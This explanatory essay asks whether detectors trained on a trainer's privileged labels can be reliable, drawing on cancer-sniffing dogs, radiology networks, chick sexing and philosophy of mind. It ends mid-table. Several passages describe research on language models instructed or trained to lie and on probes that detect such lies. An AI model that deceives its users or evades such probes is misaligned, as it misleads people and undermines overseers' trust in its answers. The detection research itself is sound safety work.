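# Learning from Privileged Labels: Can a Trainer's Hidden Knowledge Produce a Reliable Detector?

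## What a privileged label is

A privileged label is an answer that a trainer gives a learner, based on information the learner never receives. The trainer may have hidden the object that the learner must find, read a laboratory report, or staged the whole situation. The learner can connect the answer only with its own, poorer input. If the training works, the result is a detector, a learned rule for determining from that input alone whether some property is present. The detector keeps working after the trainer has left.

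Whoever hides the sample that a scent dog learns to find knows where it is. DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, say that the handler or evaluator commonly knows whether the odour is present, in both training and testing. Elliker, Sommerville and colleagues (2014), in *Key considerations for the experimental training and evaluation of cancer odour detection*, trained dogs on a row of holes, one of which held urine from a man with biopsy-confirmed prostate cancer. The handler, who did not know which hole was correct, called out the dog's choice. An investigator out of sight said whether it was right, and the handler rewarded the dog only if it was. In *Exploring canine's olfactive threshold in artificial urine for medical detection*, an operator who knows the positive sample gives the same signal through a window to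 a handler who does not, so in both studies the reward serves as a label.

Radiology uses the same arrangement, with a neural network in place of the dog. *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists’ Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* used 229,426 mammography exams, with labels taken from pathology reports. For 5,832 of the exams, a biopsy within 120 days determined whether a breast had malignant or benign findings. The label can also come much later. International Business Times' *AI Spots Hidden Signs of Pancreatic Cancer Years Before Diagnosis* describes a Mayo Clinic system called REDMOD, which researchers tested on old CT scans from 219 patients. Radiologists had found no cancer on those scans, but every patient was later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer, and that later diagnosis supplied the label.

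The last case involves a language model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) uses transcripts from a dataset called Liars' Bench, in which a user asks a model whether a statement is true. A system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. Goyal, Cen and Ho used these labels to train a probe, a small classifier that works on a neural network's internal activations. The probe receives the question, the reply and a summary of the activations, but not the system prompt.

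### Inputs, labels and errors

Let X be what the learner receives, Z what only the trainer knows, and Y the label. For the dog, X is the odour at each hole, Z is the record of which hole holds the cancer sample, and Y is the reward. For the mammogram network, X is the images, Z is the pathology report, and Y is the finding. For the lie detector, X is the question, the reply and the activations; Z is the order to deceive and the model's usual answer; and Y is "lie" or "honest". The trainer uses Z to determine Y but gives the learner only the pairs (X, Y).

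Learning from such pairs is supervised learning. *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (Sabato, 2023) describes the classical version, in which a learner uses labelled examples to search a given set of functions for the one with the smallest error on future examples. Here, a function f takes an X and returns an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the property is present.

Training also needs a loss, a penalty that depends on how far the estimate is from the label. A common choice is log loss, which is −log f(x) when the property is present and −log(1 − f(x)) when it is absent. If a detector estimates a 0.9 chance of cancer, its loss is 0.11 if the biopsy finds cancer and 2.30 if it does not, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. *Applying Data-driven Imaging Biomarker in Mammography for Breast Cancer Screening* provides a simple example of the training loop. The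 network estimates a cancer probability for an exam, the training program compares the estimate with the label and uses the error to adjust the network's parameters, and the process repeats with the next exam.

Training error is the average loss over the n training pairs, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ is the loss. Test error is the same average over cases that the trainer held back. Test error can be much higher than training error, because a learner with enough memory can reduce training error to nearly zero by storing every training case and its answer.

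No predictor that uses only X can have a lower average log loss than one that states the true probability of Y given X. Suppose that 30 per cent of scans with exactly the same pixels turn out to show cancer. The best estimate from the pixels alone is then 0.3, which gives an average loss of 0.61. The trainer can predict each result with a loss of zero because the biopsy report shows whether there is cancer.

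Held-back cases usually come from the same hospital, kennel or dataset as the training cases, but the cases a detector is later used on may not. This difference is called a distribution shift, and the test error may then be a poor guide to performance in use. Privileged labels make a particular shift likely, because a trainer can label only the cases for which Z exists. For example, doctors mostly biopsy breasts that seem suspicious, and an experimenter can label the lies he or she requested but not spontaneous ones.

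### Labels, extra information and demonstrations

The least a better-informed trainer can provide is the label alone, as in the cases above, though that label can be quite detailed. For *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, radiologists could consult histopathology reports while annotating mammograms. The network learned from their labels for whole studies, individual images and small patches, but it was not given the reports.

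A trainer can also show the learner Z during training and remove it afterwards. Researchers call Z privileged information when it is used this way, and usually write it as x*. The idea comes from Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory. According to *Privileged Information for Data Clustering* (2013), he first called the method "master-class" learning, in which a teacher supplies "hidden" information. He later replaced "hidden" with "privileged" because the information is available in training but not in testing. In one of his experiments, poetic descriptions of images of digits helped the learner more than sharper versions of the images did.

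The definition has barely changed since. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (2026) defines privileged information as an additional variable that the learner observes during training. Sabato's example is a classifier that can train on both low- and high-resolution images but will have only low-resolution ones at a poorly equipped field site. In *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (2015), X is a biopsy image and Z is the medical report on it. A learner could predict the report from the image and then classify with both, but the authors think predicting the report is probably harder than telling cancerous tissue from healthy tissue. A learner trained with Z therefore still has to decide what to do without it.

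The trainer can also perform the task while knowing Z and let the learner copy. For example, an instructor who knows which cupboard holds the drugs might teach a novice to search a room by walking straight to that cupboard. The instructor finds the drugs without error, but the novice learns very little about searching.

A privileged label can also be noisy, meaning wrong some of the time, because "privileged" describes only where the label comes from. The mammogram researchers treated exams with no matching biopsy as having no findings, so a cancer that nobody biopsied within the 120 days would be recorded as a healthy breast.

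Staging the situation does not guarantee a correct label either. *Did you lie?* (2026) surveyed seven families of "model organisms", language models deliberately trained to show a fault such as lying. It found limited evidence that these models hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. If a model does not hold the belief, the label "lie" is wrong.

Weak-to-strong generalization is the reverse case, in which the trainer knows less than the learner. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability to see how far GPT-4 would outperform its supervisor.

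### What makes a detector reliable

A reliable detector has a known and acceptable error rate on the cases where people will use it. In *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research*, Lazarowski, Krichbaum and colleagues (2020) use the two standard measures, sensitivity (the probability of a response when the target is present) and specificity (the share of non-targets that the dog correctly ignores). Both are needed because a dog that alerts at everything has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

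REDMOD flagged 73 per cent of the scans from patients who were later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer, against 39 per cent for radiologists, and it correctly cleared just over 81 per cent of healthy scans in a separate group. How useful its alerts are depends on how common hidden tumours are among the people scanned. If, hypothetically, one person in 1,000 had a hidden tumour, about one alert in 260 would be correct. At one in 100, it would be about one in 27. This is presumably why the developers have high-risk patients in mind, such as people with new-onset diabetes, as FOX 9's *AI detects pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier, Mayo study shows* reports.

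Many studies instead report a single summary, the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC). It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC measures only ranking. A detector is calibrated if its estimates match how often the property occurs, so about 80 per cent of the cases to which it gives an 80 per cent chance should have the property. Halving every estimate of a calibrated detector would leave the AUC unchanged but make the estimates far too low. *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction*, which covers some 3.5 million Swedish adults, reports calibration and discrimination (the ranking part) as separate results.

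The remaining choice is which cases to use to judge the detector. Elliker and colleagues ended with two dogs that seemed to have learned the task, then tested them on urine from new donors. The tests were double-blind, so neither the handler nor the investigators present knew where the cancer sample was.

| Correct choices | Dog A | Dog B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All runs in the second stage of training | 75.8% | 41.6% |
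| The 30 runs before testing | 80% | 50% |
| Double-blind tests, new donors | 13% (4 of 31) | 25% (4 of 16) |
| Guessing among four holes | 25% | 25% |

The trainers had been convinced that Dog A could smell prostate cancer. They had some evidence from unfamiliar samples, since it once picked the right hole in six of eight training runs. It then failed a 15-run test, trained for about eight more months, and failed a 16-run test. Elliker and colleagues think the dogs most likely memorized individual donors' smells, because the team had 50 cancer samples for training and had to present some donors' urine repeatedly.

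The failure does not show that the smell is absent. *Feasibility of integrating canine olfaction with chemical and microbial profiling of urine* reports a double-blind pilot in which two other dogs each found five of seven cancers, with specificities of 76 and 70 per cent, though seven cancers is a small sample.

Testing on fresh cases does not always expose the problem. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a network to find hip fractures on X-rays, and it reached an AUC of 0.78 on an ordinary test set. When they picked test cases so that patients with and without fractures matched on variables such as age, recent falls, scanner and order priority, the AUC fell to 0.52. The network had been relying mostly on shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the label in the training data but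 are not the property itself. Another team's fracture detector stayed at 0.99 in a similar check that matched on fewer variables, so the problem comes from particular detectors and their data, not from X-rays in general.

A sceptic might say that in all these cases the trainer does the detecting and the learner only stores the results. The answers to four questions determine whether the sceptic is right and whether a privileged label can produce a reliable detector.

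Training can work only if X contains information about the label. If prostate cancer leaves no trace in the smell of urine, no schedule of rewards will teach a detector to find it there. Experts' failure to find a signal is weak evidence that it is absent, since REDMOD detected signs in scans that radiologists had passed as clear.

Even if the information is there, a learner may not be able to extract it from labels with a practical number of examples and amount of computation. Elliker and colleagues trained their dogs on all the samples a major research hospital could supply, but these were not enough.

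Training may pick out something that happened to accompany the intended property instead of the property itself. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examined eight existing probes and found that many track whether a reply follows instructions, or how likely the reply was, instead of whether it is true.

The result may not carry over to cases that nobody can label. Lazarowski and colleagues point out that in a real search no one knows where the target is. *Canine detection for biodiversity protection* reports a certification test in which the researchers planted every target, and cautions that real sites may hold odours nobody planted. Someone can at least check a dog's answer afterwards by opening the suitcase. For strategic deception, in which an AI system misleads people to bring something about, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties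 with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have examples they could confidently label as deceptive or honest.

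## The objection that the trainer does the detecting

The sceptic's complaint that the trainer does the detecting and the learner only stores the results resembles the charge that an explanation commits the homunculus fallacy. Philosophers of mind use this name for the mistake of explaining a capacity by positing an inner agent, or homunculus ("little man"), that already has it. An explanation of vision commits the fallacy if it says that the eye sends a picture to the brain, where something looks at it. Looking at a picture is already seeing, so the explanation needs another homunculus inside the first, and so on without end. Nizami (2017), in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, traces warnings against the idea back to Descartes and recounts the philosopher Anthony Kenny's charge that Descartes committed the fallacy while warning against it.

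Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence whom Nizami quotes, came closer to the case of a trained detector. In 1980 he complained of psychological models that rely on an intelligent agent, "usually off stage", who does all the impressive work. A trainer is also off stage, because the dog picks the right hole but the trainer already knew which one it was.

This objection could mean that training a detector requires an existing detector, that the learned system merely stores the trainer's answers, or that its outputs are about cancer or lying only because the trainer intends them to be. No single text seems to set out the objection in full, so all three versions are reconstructed from arguments about brains, computers and language models.

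### Homunculi that get simpler

The usual defence of homunculi is that an explanation can use them if each is simpler than the last. The psychologist Fred Attneave argued in 1961 that a regress starts only if the inner agent has to do everything. If each agent does part of the work and leaves less for the next, the series ends.

Daniel Dennett made the idea famous in *Brainstorms* (1978). A programmer who wants a computer to understand something breaks the problem into tasks such as recognizing, distinguishing and ignoring, as if handing them to a committee of clerks. The programmer then splits each clerk's task among duller clerks. The clerks at the bottom only have to pick the larger of two numbers, and a machine can replace them.

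Nizami thinks that Attneave and Dennett redefined the homunculus instead of removing it. He argues that theorists introduced the inner agent to do what a whole mind does, so every agent in the series must be as capable as the one before. He adds that neurons do not sit inside other neurons and could at most form a chain of command, like an army's, which is not the nesting that Attneave described. His most serious point, which the philosopher Joseph Margolis had made in 1980, is that even choosing the larger number, as Dennett describes it, is a small act of judgement. On this view, Dennett has divided a purposeful capacity into simpler purposeful capacities and never reached parts with no purpose.

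The demand for equally capable agents seems to beg the question, since Dennett's whole proposal is that they need not be equal. Margolis's point is harder to dismiss, but it matters more for a theory of mind than for an account of how a detector works. A probe, for example, multiplies each activation xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products and a constant b, and turns the total into an estimate between 0 and 1:

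p = 1 / (1 + e^−(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b))

In training with log loss, each labelled case changes each weight by η(y − p)xᵢ, where η is a small step size. The trainer's verdict enters only as y, which is 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest reply. After training, the probe no longer uses y. It only multiplies, adds and applies one fixed curve, and none of these steps requires anyone to know what a lie is. Dennett's defence therefore adequately answers the question of whether the probe can do the job without an inner expert.

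### Does it take a detector to train a detector?

The regress version replaces the chain of little men with a chain of trainers:

1. A trainer can label a case correctly only if the trainer can tell whether the property is present.
2. Anyone who can tell whether the property is present already has a detector for it.
3. That detector also came from training, so it needed a trainer who had a detector.

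It would follow that nobody could ever have trained the first one.

The argument wrongly treats knowing the answer as having a detector, which works from X alone. The person who hides a urine sample may be unable to smell the difference, but he knows where the sample is because he put it there, so he needs no earlier detector of the same kind.

Chick sexing at first looks like a real example of a regress. Egg producers want to stop feeding male chicks as early as possible, but on the first day the visible difference is in a pinhead-sized bump, called the bead, inside the vent. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) reports that trainees learned by sexing live birds, and experts then checked their calls. Those experts had presumably learned the same way from earlier experts.

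The chain began, though, with people who had no expert to learn from. They found a way to sex day-old chicks by eye in Japan in the 1920s, millennia after people began farming poultry. But they could find out a chick's sex by other means, since a rooster's comb appears about a month after hatching and dissection reveals the sex at once. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, supposes that they learned the cues by direct observation. Later sexers still settled disagreements by cutting the bird open on the spot and examining its sex organs.

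Someone still has to recognize a comb or a testis, but that is an easier task with a different input, and nobody learned it from a chick sexer. The chain of trainers ends much as Dennett's chain of clerks does.

The regress objection is stronger when the trainer has only X to go on. A radiologist who labels scans just by looking at them is using one detector to train another, and the new detector will tend to repeat the radiologist's mistakes.

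### Where a brain gets its teaching signal

A related problem arises within a single brain. If brains use supervised learning, some part of the brain must apparently have the right answers already, so the explanation again relies on a homunculus, this time as the teacher.

Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart offered a solution in *Forward Models: Supervised Learning with a Distal Teacher* (1992). Someone learning to throw a ball can see where it lands and knows where it should have landed, but nobody tells them which muscle commands would have put it there. The available correction is distal, meaning that it concerns the outcome, but the learner needs a correction for the action.

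Let u be the action, v the outcome and v* the outcome the learner wants. The learner can observe the miss, v* − v. To correct the action, it also has to know how the outcome changes when the action changes, ∂v/∂u. Jordan and Rumelhart's learner estimates this for itself. It tries various actions, predicts what each will do and compares its predictions with what happens, which gives it a "forward model" v̂ of the outcome. It then adjusts the parameters w that produce its actions in the direction

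(∂u/∂w)ᵀ (∂v̂/∂u)ᵀ (v* − v)

This formula propagates the miss back through the forward model to compute a correction for the action. The forward model need not be exact, because the miss is measured from the actual outcome. If the model gets the rough direction of the correction right, the learner can keep improving.

No part of this system starts with the right muscle commands. The forward model learns by comparing its predictions with what actually happens. Something must still set v*, the place where the ball should land, but choosing that target is much easier than working out how to throw the ball there.

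*Forward Models* deals with actions, but a detector needs a target for its judgements. *An internal teacher for neural computation* (1997) suggests one possible source. Cortical modules process different inputs, and signals between them might train them to find what varies together across those inputs. For instance, a module for sound and a module for sight could each use the other's output as a rough label, although neither has the correct answer. The evidence is two sets of computational experiments, which show that such a teacher is possible but not that brains have one.

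### Does the learner only store the trainer's answers?

The smuggling version accepts that the trainer may know the answer by another route. It concerns what the learner ends up with:

1. The trainer supplies the right answers during training.
2. Training changes the learner until its answers match the trainer's.
3. So any right answer the learner gives is one that the trainer put there.

This is a fair description of a learner that memorizes, and a neural network can memorize even randomly assigned labels. We can check for memorization by testing the learner on new cases whose answers the trainer never supplied. A learner that has only memorized answers has none stored for a new case, so it will be right about half the time if the two possible answers are equally common. A learner that does reliably better must be getting information about the answer from X, provided that nobody is leaking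 it the answer. Elliker and colleagues' dogs failed this test on urine from new donors, so the smuggling version seems to be roughly true of those dogs.

Nizami (2015), in *Homunculus strides again*, makes an argument about neuroscience that might seem to survive the test. Neuroscientists often present stimuli to an animal, count the electrical spikes in a neuron and calculate how much information the counts carry about the stimuli. To do this calculation, they must know which stimuli they presented and how often, and nothing inside the animal's head has this information. Nizami concludes that the result shows, at best, how well the neuroscientists can tell the stimuli apart from the activity of the animal's neurons.

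The same objection could be made to a probe. When a probe separates lies from honest replies, researchers have used labels to find a difference in the language model's activations that the model itself may not use. This is a good reason to be cautious about what the model "knows", but the probe still counts as a detector, because a detector only has to let its users tell the cases apart.

### What chick sexers learn from verdicts

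Professional chick sexers pass the new-case test every working day, because they have no stored answer for a chick they have never seen. The five sexers Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed estimated their own best accuracy at 99.4 per cent on average, at about 960 birds an hour. Biederman and Shiffrar find these estimates credible because employers kept careful records and paid by the number of birds correctly sexed. One hatchery in the 1960s paid one cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each error, so a sexer who was right 97 per cent of the time would have lost money.

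The sexers did not rely on the fact that about half of all chicks are male, either. If a tray of 100 was turning out lopsided, they resisted assigning the remaining hard cases to the sex with fewer chicks so far. If they doubted their calls, they went through the whole batch again.

Philosophers like the example because the experts often cannot explain their decisions. Horsey quotes a sexer who recalled a colleague's remark: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." If an expert cannot state the cue, it is hard to see how he could have given it directly to a trainee.

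Chick sexers' inability to explain how they judge is easy to exaggerate. Biederman and Shiffrar's sexers knew that they were looking at the bead, and some described males as "round" and females as "pointy". Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, could circle the critical area in photographs. It is also unclear how much instruction trainees received. Horsey describes training in which teachers explicitly point out the cues, but none of the five sexers remembered seeing even a simple diagram.

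Biederman and Shiffrar tested how much of the skill a novice could acquire from a written rule, rather than from verdicts. Students and faculty members who had never sexed a chick judged 18 photographs of chicks' vents, half of them male. One group then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead and that it is rounded in males and pointed or flat in females. Both groups judged the same photographs again in a different order, and neither group was told which answers had been right.

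The novices who read the sheet improved from 60.5 to 84 per cent correct, while those who did not fell from 59 to 54.1 per cent. (The paper describes the 36 novices as split in half but reports 16 in the uninstructed group.) The five professionals scored only 72 per cent, partly because the photographs showed rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the types by how common they are, the expected scores rose to 84.1 per cent for the professionals and 89.8 per cent for the instructed novices.

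This does not mean that a minute's reading replaces years of practice, since sexers of live birds can squeeze the bead and watch it change shape, and the novices had never held a chick. The novices' errors are more informative. The correlation between the novices' and the professionals' scores on each photograph rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 afterwards, so the novices were now missing mostly the same photographs as the professionals.

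The professionals were most likely already using something close to the written rule. If so, they had learned a general rule about shape from years of verdicts on individual birds, without anyone showing it to them in a diagram. This is only a reasonable inference, because the evidence comes from just five professionals and 18 photographs. It still counts against the smuggling version of the objection, because the professionals could not have got the sex of a new bird from verdicts on earlier birds alone.

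### Answers hidden in the input

A trainer could also covertly pass knowledge to the learner without supplying any answers, by choosing how to describe the cases. Critics made this charge against one of the most disputed neural networks of the 1980s.

Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* offered an alternative to the standard view that children learn a rule for forming the past tense. As Seidenberg and Plaut (2014) describe it in *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents*, Rumelhart and McClelland's network took the sound of a verb's present tense and produced the sound of its past tense. It had two layers and learned by adjusting its weights in proportion to its errors. It used the same procedure for regular verbs such as "bake" and irregular ones such as "take". That procedure also produced past tenses for verbs that had not appeared in its training, so the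 network had not just stored a list.

Lachter and Bever (1988), in *The relation between linguistic structure and associative theories of language learning*, replied that some such models had rule-based linguistic representations built in, and that others used arbitrary devices that made them imitate the effects of rules. On this view, the network was right about new verbs because its designers had already done the linguistic analysis when they chose the coding.

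Rumelhart and McClelland's scheme shows how a coding could do this. It broke words into overlapping pieces of three sounds, counting the edge of the word as a sound. The regular past ending depends on how the verb ends. It is a t sound in "baked", a d sound in "bared", and an extra syllable in "baited". The piece made of the verb's last two sounds and the edge of the word gives the network exactly the part that determines the past ending. The scheme also had odd gaps. It broke the invented words "papatap" and "patapap" into the same set of pieces, so the network could not tell them apart.

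Connectionists, researchers who modelled the mind with neural networks, answered by building another network. In *Implementations are not conceptualizations*, MacWhinney and Leinbach (1991) changed the coding of sounds, used a larger set of verbs with realistic frequencies and trained the network by back-propagation, which passes errors back through several layers. They report that it learned the past tense much better than the original and dealt with the criticisms of the old coding. It did not reproduce the early period in which children get irregular verbs right. MacWhinney and Leinbach took its success as evidence that many of the criticisms applied to one particular program and not to neural networks in general.

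That seems a good answer to the charge that the model's success came entirely from its original coding. It does not show that a network can learn without a helpful coding, since MacWhinney and Leinbach designed theirs too. Seidenberg and Plaut concede that a system with nothing built in could not learn at all. They doubt that either side clearly won. Even Pinker and Prince, the model's most influential critics, did not claim that such networks could not learn the rule. In a newsgroup exchange, Harnad (1988) quotes them as denying that they had ever said this was impossible "in principle".

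The new-case test also gave a mixed result. Seidenberg and Plaut list mistakes such as "toureder" for the past tense of "tour". Critics contrasted these with people's ability to add the regular ending even to a verb as strange as "ploamph". But people also depend on resemblance to familiar words. When Jean Berko asked adults in 1958 for the past tense of the invented verb "gling", 75 per cent of their answers were "glang" or "glung".

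It matters whether a detector's designer gives it general knowledge of the problem or the answer in a particular case. A designer who feeds a mammography network high-resolution images because tumours can be small has used general knowledge, and the network still has to find the tumour. But including a feature derived from the biopsy report gives the network the answer. Researchers can check how much the coding contributes by changing it, as MacWhinney and Leinbach did, or by keeping it and shuffling the training labels. If the detector does just as well on new cases after training on shuffled labels, it did not learn its skill from the labels.

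### Whose meaning is it?

A detector could pass all these tests and still, on the meaning version, not be detecting anything by itself:

1. A detector's output is a number or a movement, and nothing in the number 0.9 makes it about cancer.
2. It is about cancer only because the trainer intended it to be and the users read it that way.
3. Detecting cancer means producing something that is about cancer.
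4. So the people do the detecting, and the network is one of their instruments.

The nearest published arguments concern computers and brains. Nizami quotes the philosopher John Searle's claim that without a homunculus "there is no computation, just an electronic circuit". Nizami also quotes the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg, who holds that planning and interpretation happen in the programmer's mind, which makes the programmer the homunculus. Extending this argument from programmers to trainers is a small reconstruction.

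Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) contains the most developed reply. He distinguished indicating from representing. One thing indicates another if it would not occur without the other, as the rings in a tree trunk indicate the tree's age. An indicator cannot be wrong, because rings that could appear for some other reason would not indicate age, but a representation has the job of indicating something and can fail at it. A fuel gauge gets its job from the people who make and use it, so Dretske would accept the meaning version for fuel gauges. He wanted to know whether anything could acquire such a job without someone assigning it.

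Dretske thought that learning could make an internal state control behavior because of what it indicates. Suppose an animal has an internal state C that indicates some condition F, and a certain movement is rewarded only when F holds. Each reward strengthens the connection between C and the movement, until C causes the movement because it indicates F. Dretske called this the recruitment of an indicator, and he held that it gives C the function of indicating F. If C later occurs when F is absent, the animal is mistaken. In a thermostat, by contrast, the metal strip controls the furnace because an engineer knew what the strip indicates.

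A dog or network with a trainer falls somewhere in between. The trainer chooses what to reward, but his intention does not determine which internal state the rewards will recruit. If he unthinkingly wraps every explosive sample in the same tape, the dog may well learn to find tape, even though he intends it to find explosives. This is a real difficulty for the meaning version, because the trainer's intention alone cannot settle what a trained detector responds to.

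Jerry Fodor had already attacked an earlier form of the theory in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984). That version, from Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), relied on a learning period. A state meant whatever it carried information about while the learner was still being corrected, and it could be false only afterwards. Fodor doubted that there was a principled line between learning a concept and using it, and he argued that the line would not help even if it existed.

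One of Biederman and Shiffrar's photographs shows a female whose bead looks rounded from the camera's angle, and all five professionals called her male. A sexer's training might happen to include no such females. If one had turned up, she would have triggered the sexer's "male" response just as she does after training. So even during training, the sexer would have given that response to both males and round-looking females. The learning period was supposed to explain how errors are possible, but if it fixes the response's meaning, the response means that wider category, and calling this female male is not an error.

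A trainer would have corrected the call, but the sexer would then have learned something different. What the corrected sexer's response would mean does not settle what the actual sexer's response means. Appealing to what the trainer had in mind would concede the meaning version of the objection.

The account in *Explaining Behavior* avoids part of the objection by replacing the learning period with a function, which depends on which fact explains the recruitment. Calls of "male" earned approval because the birds were male, and round-looking females played no part because training included none. A critic can answer that roundness explains the approval equally well, since every round bead in training belonged to a male. Dretske's essay *Misrepresentation* (1986) offers an answer to this kind of problem. If a learner can keep acquiring new cues for the same thing, its state does not have the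 function of indicating any single cue, because the cues change and only the thing itself stays constant.

Ruth Millikan, who also defended explanations by function, looked at how a signal is used. The hatchery sends "female" chicks to be raised as layers, and this succeeds only if they are female, whatever their beads look like. On her approach, the verdict is therefore about sex. Fodor instead preferred to say that errors depend on correct uses, but correct uses don't depend on errors. On his view, females with round-looking beads get called male only because males get called male. Philosophers have not agreed on any of these replies.

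Dretske's and Millikan's replies at least show how a state could have a meaning that does not come from a trainer's intention. It is more doubtful that a cancer network has such a state, because nothing goes well or badly for the network itself. But the network's reliability does not depend on whether it has one. A mercury thermometer has no meanings of its own, yet anyone can check whether it is accurate. Similarly, the hospital can decide what counts as an error and measure how often the network makes one.

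Fodor's problem has a practical counterpart in shortcuts. If a shortcut accompanies the target in every training case, the trainer has to find new cases in which one is present without the other. Finding such cases took up most of the chick sexers' training. They estimated that they reached 95 per cent accuracy in about two and a half months, but needed between two and six years, at roughly a million birds a year, to learn the rare types.

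## What the learner's input must contain

Chick sexers can learn from years of practice because the bead usually differs between males and females. More generally, the input X limits how well any detector can perform, even when the training labels are perfect.

### How training averages out Z

Take all the cases that have exactly the same input x. Let Y be 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent, and let p be the share of these cases in which it is present. The learner cannot tell the cases apart, so it has to give one estimate, q, for all of them. Under squared loss, (Y − q)², the average penalty is

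p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, so the learner cannot change it. The other term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the best estimate is p.

Log loss leads to the same place. The average penalty is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), and its slope with respect to q is

(q − p) / (q(1 − q))

The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the penalty is lowest at q = p. The same argument works for every x, so the function with the lowest average loss is f*(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x).

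This depends on the choice of loss. If the penalty were the absolute difference between label and estimate, the average would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is lowest at q = 0 or q = 1 (unless p is exactly one half). The learner would then report the more common answer instead of the probability p.

The trainer's information Z enters only through an average. Cases with the same x can have different values of Z, and

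P(Y = 1 | X = x) = Σ P(Y = 1 | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z | X = x)

where the sum runs over every value z that Z can take. If Z settles the answer, the first factor is always 0 or 1, and the sum is simply the fraction of cases with input x in which the trainer would say yes. This is why 0.3 was the best estimate for the scans with identical pixels, even though the biopsy reports settled every case.

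All this describes the minimum of the average loss over unlimited cases. A real learner has finitely many labels and may not reach that minimum.

### The lowest possible error

If a detector must answer yes or no, the most accurate rule says yes when f*(x) is above one half. It is then wrong with probability f*(x) or 1 − f*(x), whichever is smaller. The average over all inputs is the Bayes error:

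R* = E[min(f*(X), 1 − f*(X))]

No rule that uses only X makes fewer mistakes. The trainer, who also has Z, may make none.

A more general limit concerns information. Let H(Y) be the lowest average log loss available to someone who knows only how common the property is, and H(Y | X) the lowest available to someone who also sees X. The difference, I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), is the information that X holds about Y. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that for any output f(X) computed from X,

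I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

Processing X cannot create information about the answer, though it can lose some. A larger network, a sharper filter or a cleverer summary does not change this, because each only processes X.

The theorem applies only if the output has no connection with Y except through X. This condition holds for new cases but not for training cases. Training adjusted f to fit their labels, so the output on a training case can contain information about Y that was never in X. Accuracy on the training set can therefore exceed the ceiling.

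### One sensor and two

Suppose that 10 per cent of cases have some property and that the trainer always knows which ones. The learner has one sensor, which is right 80 per cent of the time whether or not the property is present. After an alarm, the probability of the property is

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 0.31

False alarms outnumber true ones because cases without the property are nine times as common as cases with it. Even after an alarm, the property is probably absent, so the most accurate rule never flags anything. It is wrong 10 per cent of the time, while a rule that follows the sensor is wrong 20 per cent of the time.

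We can now add a second sensor that is also right 80 per cent of the time and whose mistakes are independent of the first one's. The table gives the expected counts for 1,000 cases.

| Sensor readings | Property present | Property absent | Probability of the property |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor: alarm | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| One sensor: no alarm | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |
| Two sensors: both alarm | 64 | 36 | 64% |
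| Two sensors: one alarm | 32 | 288 | 10% |
| Two sensors: no alarm | 4 | 576 | 0.7% |

Two alarms raise the probability above one half, to 0.064 / (0.064 + 0.036) = 64 per cent, so the detector should now flag those cases. This rule makes 36 false alarms and misses 36 cases, and the error falls to 7.2 per cent. The improvement came from better input, since the trainer was already right every time and better labels were not possible. A second sensor that only repeated the first would not have helped either.

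The single sensor holds information, even though a detector that never flags anything has the lowest error rate. The sensor lowers the best possible log loss from 0.325 to 0.252, while the lowest error rate stays at 10 per cent. The information becomes useful if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, never flagging does 300 units of harm per 1,000 cases (100 misses) and following the sensor does 240 (180 false alarms and 20 misses). Users can choose between these policies if the detector reports a 31 per cent probability when the sensor fires, but not if it reports only "no".

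### When the label is a secret coin

In the limiting case, X contains no information about the label. Suppose the trainer secretly tosses a fair coin for each example and labels the example by the result. The coin is independent of X, so P(Y = 1 | X = x) is one half for every x, and the Bayes error is 50 per cent.

A learner that memorizes the training cases can still get every training label right, as long as no two inputs are identical. On new cases it scores 50 per cent on average, as does every other rule, because a coin toss matches any answer half the time. If the memorizer gives estimates of 0.99 and 0.01 on new tosses, its average log loss is about 2.3, compared with 0.69 for a constant estimate of 0.5. A small test might not expose the problem, since pure guessing gets at least 14 of 20 new cases right about 6 per cent of the time.

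Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran a similar experiment on real image-recognition networks. They replaced the labels with random ones in two standard datasets, CIFAR10 (50,000 training images in 10 classes) and ImageNet (about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes), and left the training settings unchanged. The figures below are for networks trained without regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely.

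| Labels | Correct on training images | Correct on new images | Guessing |
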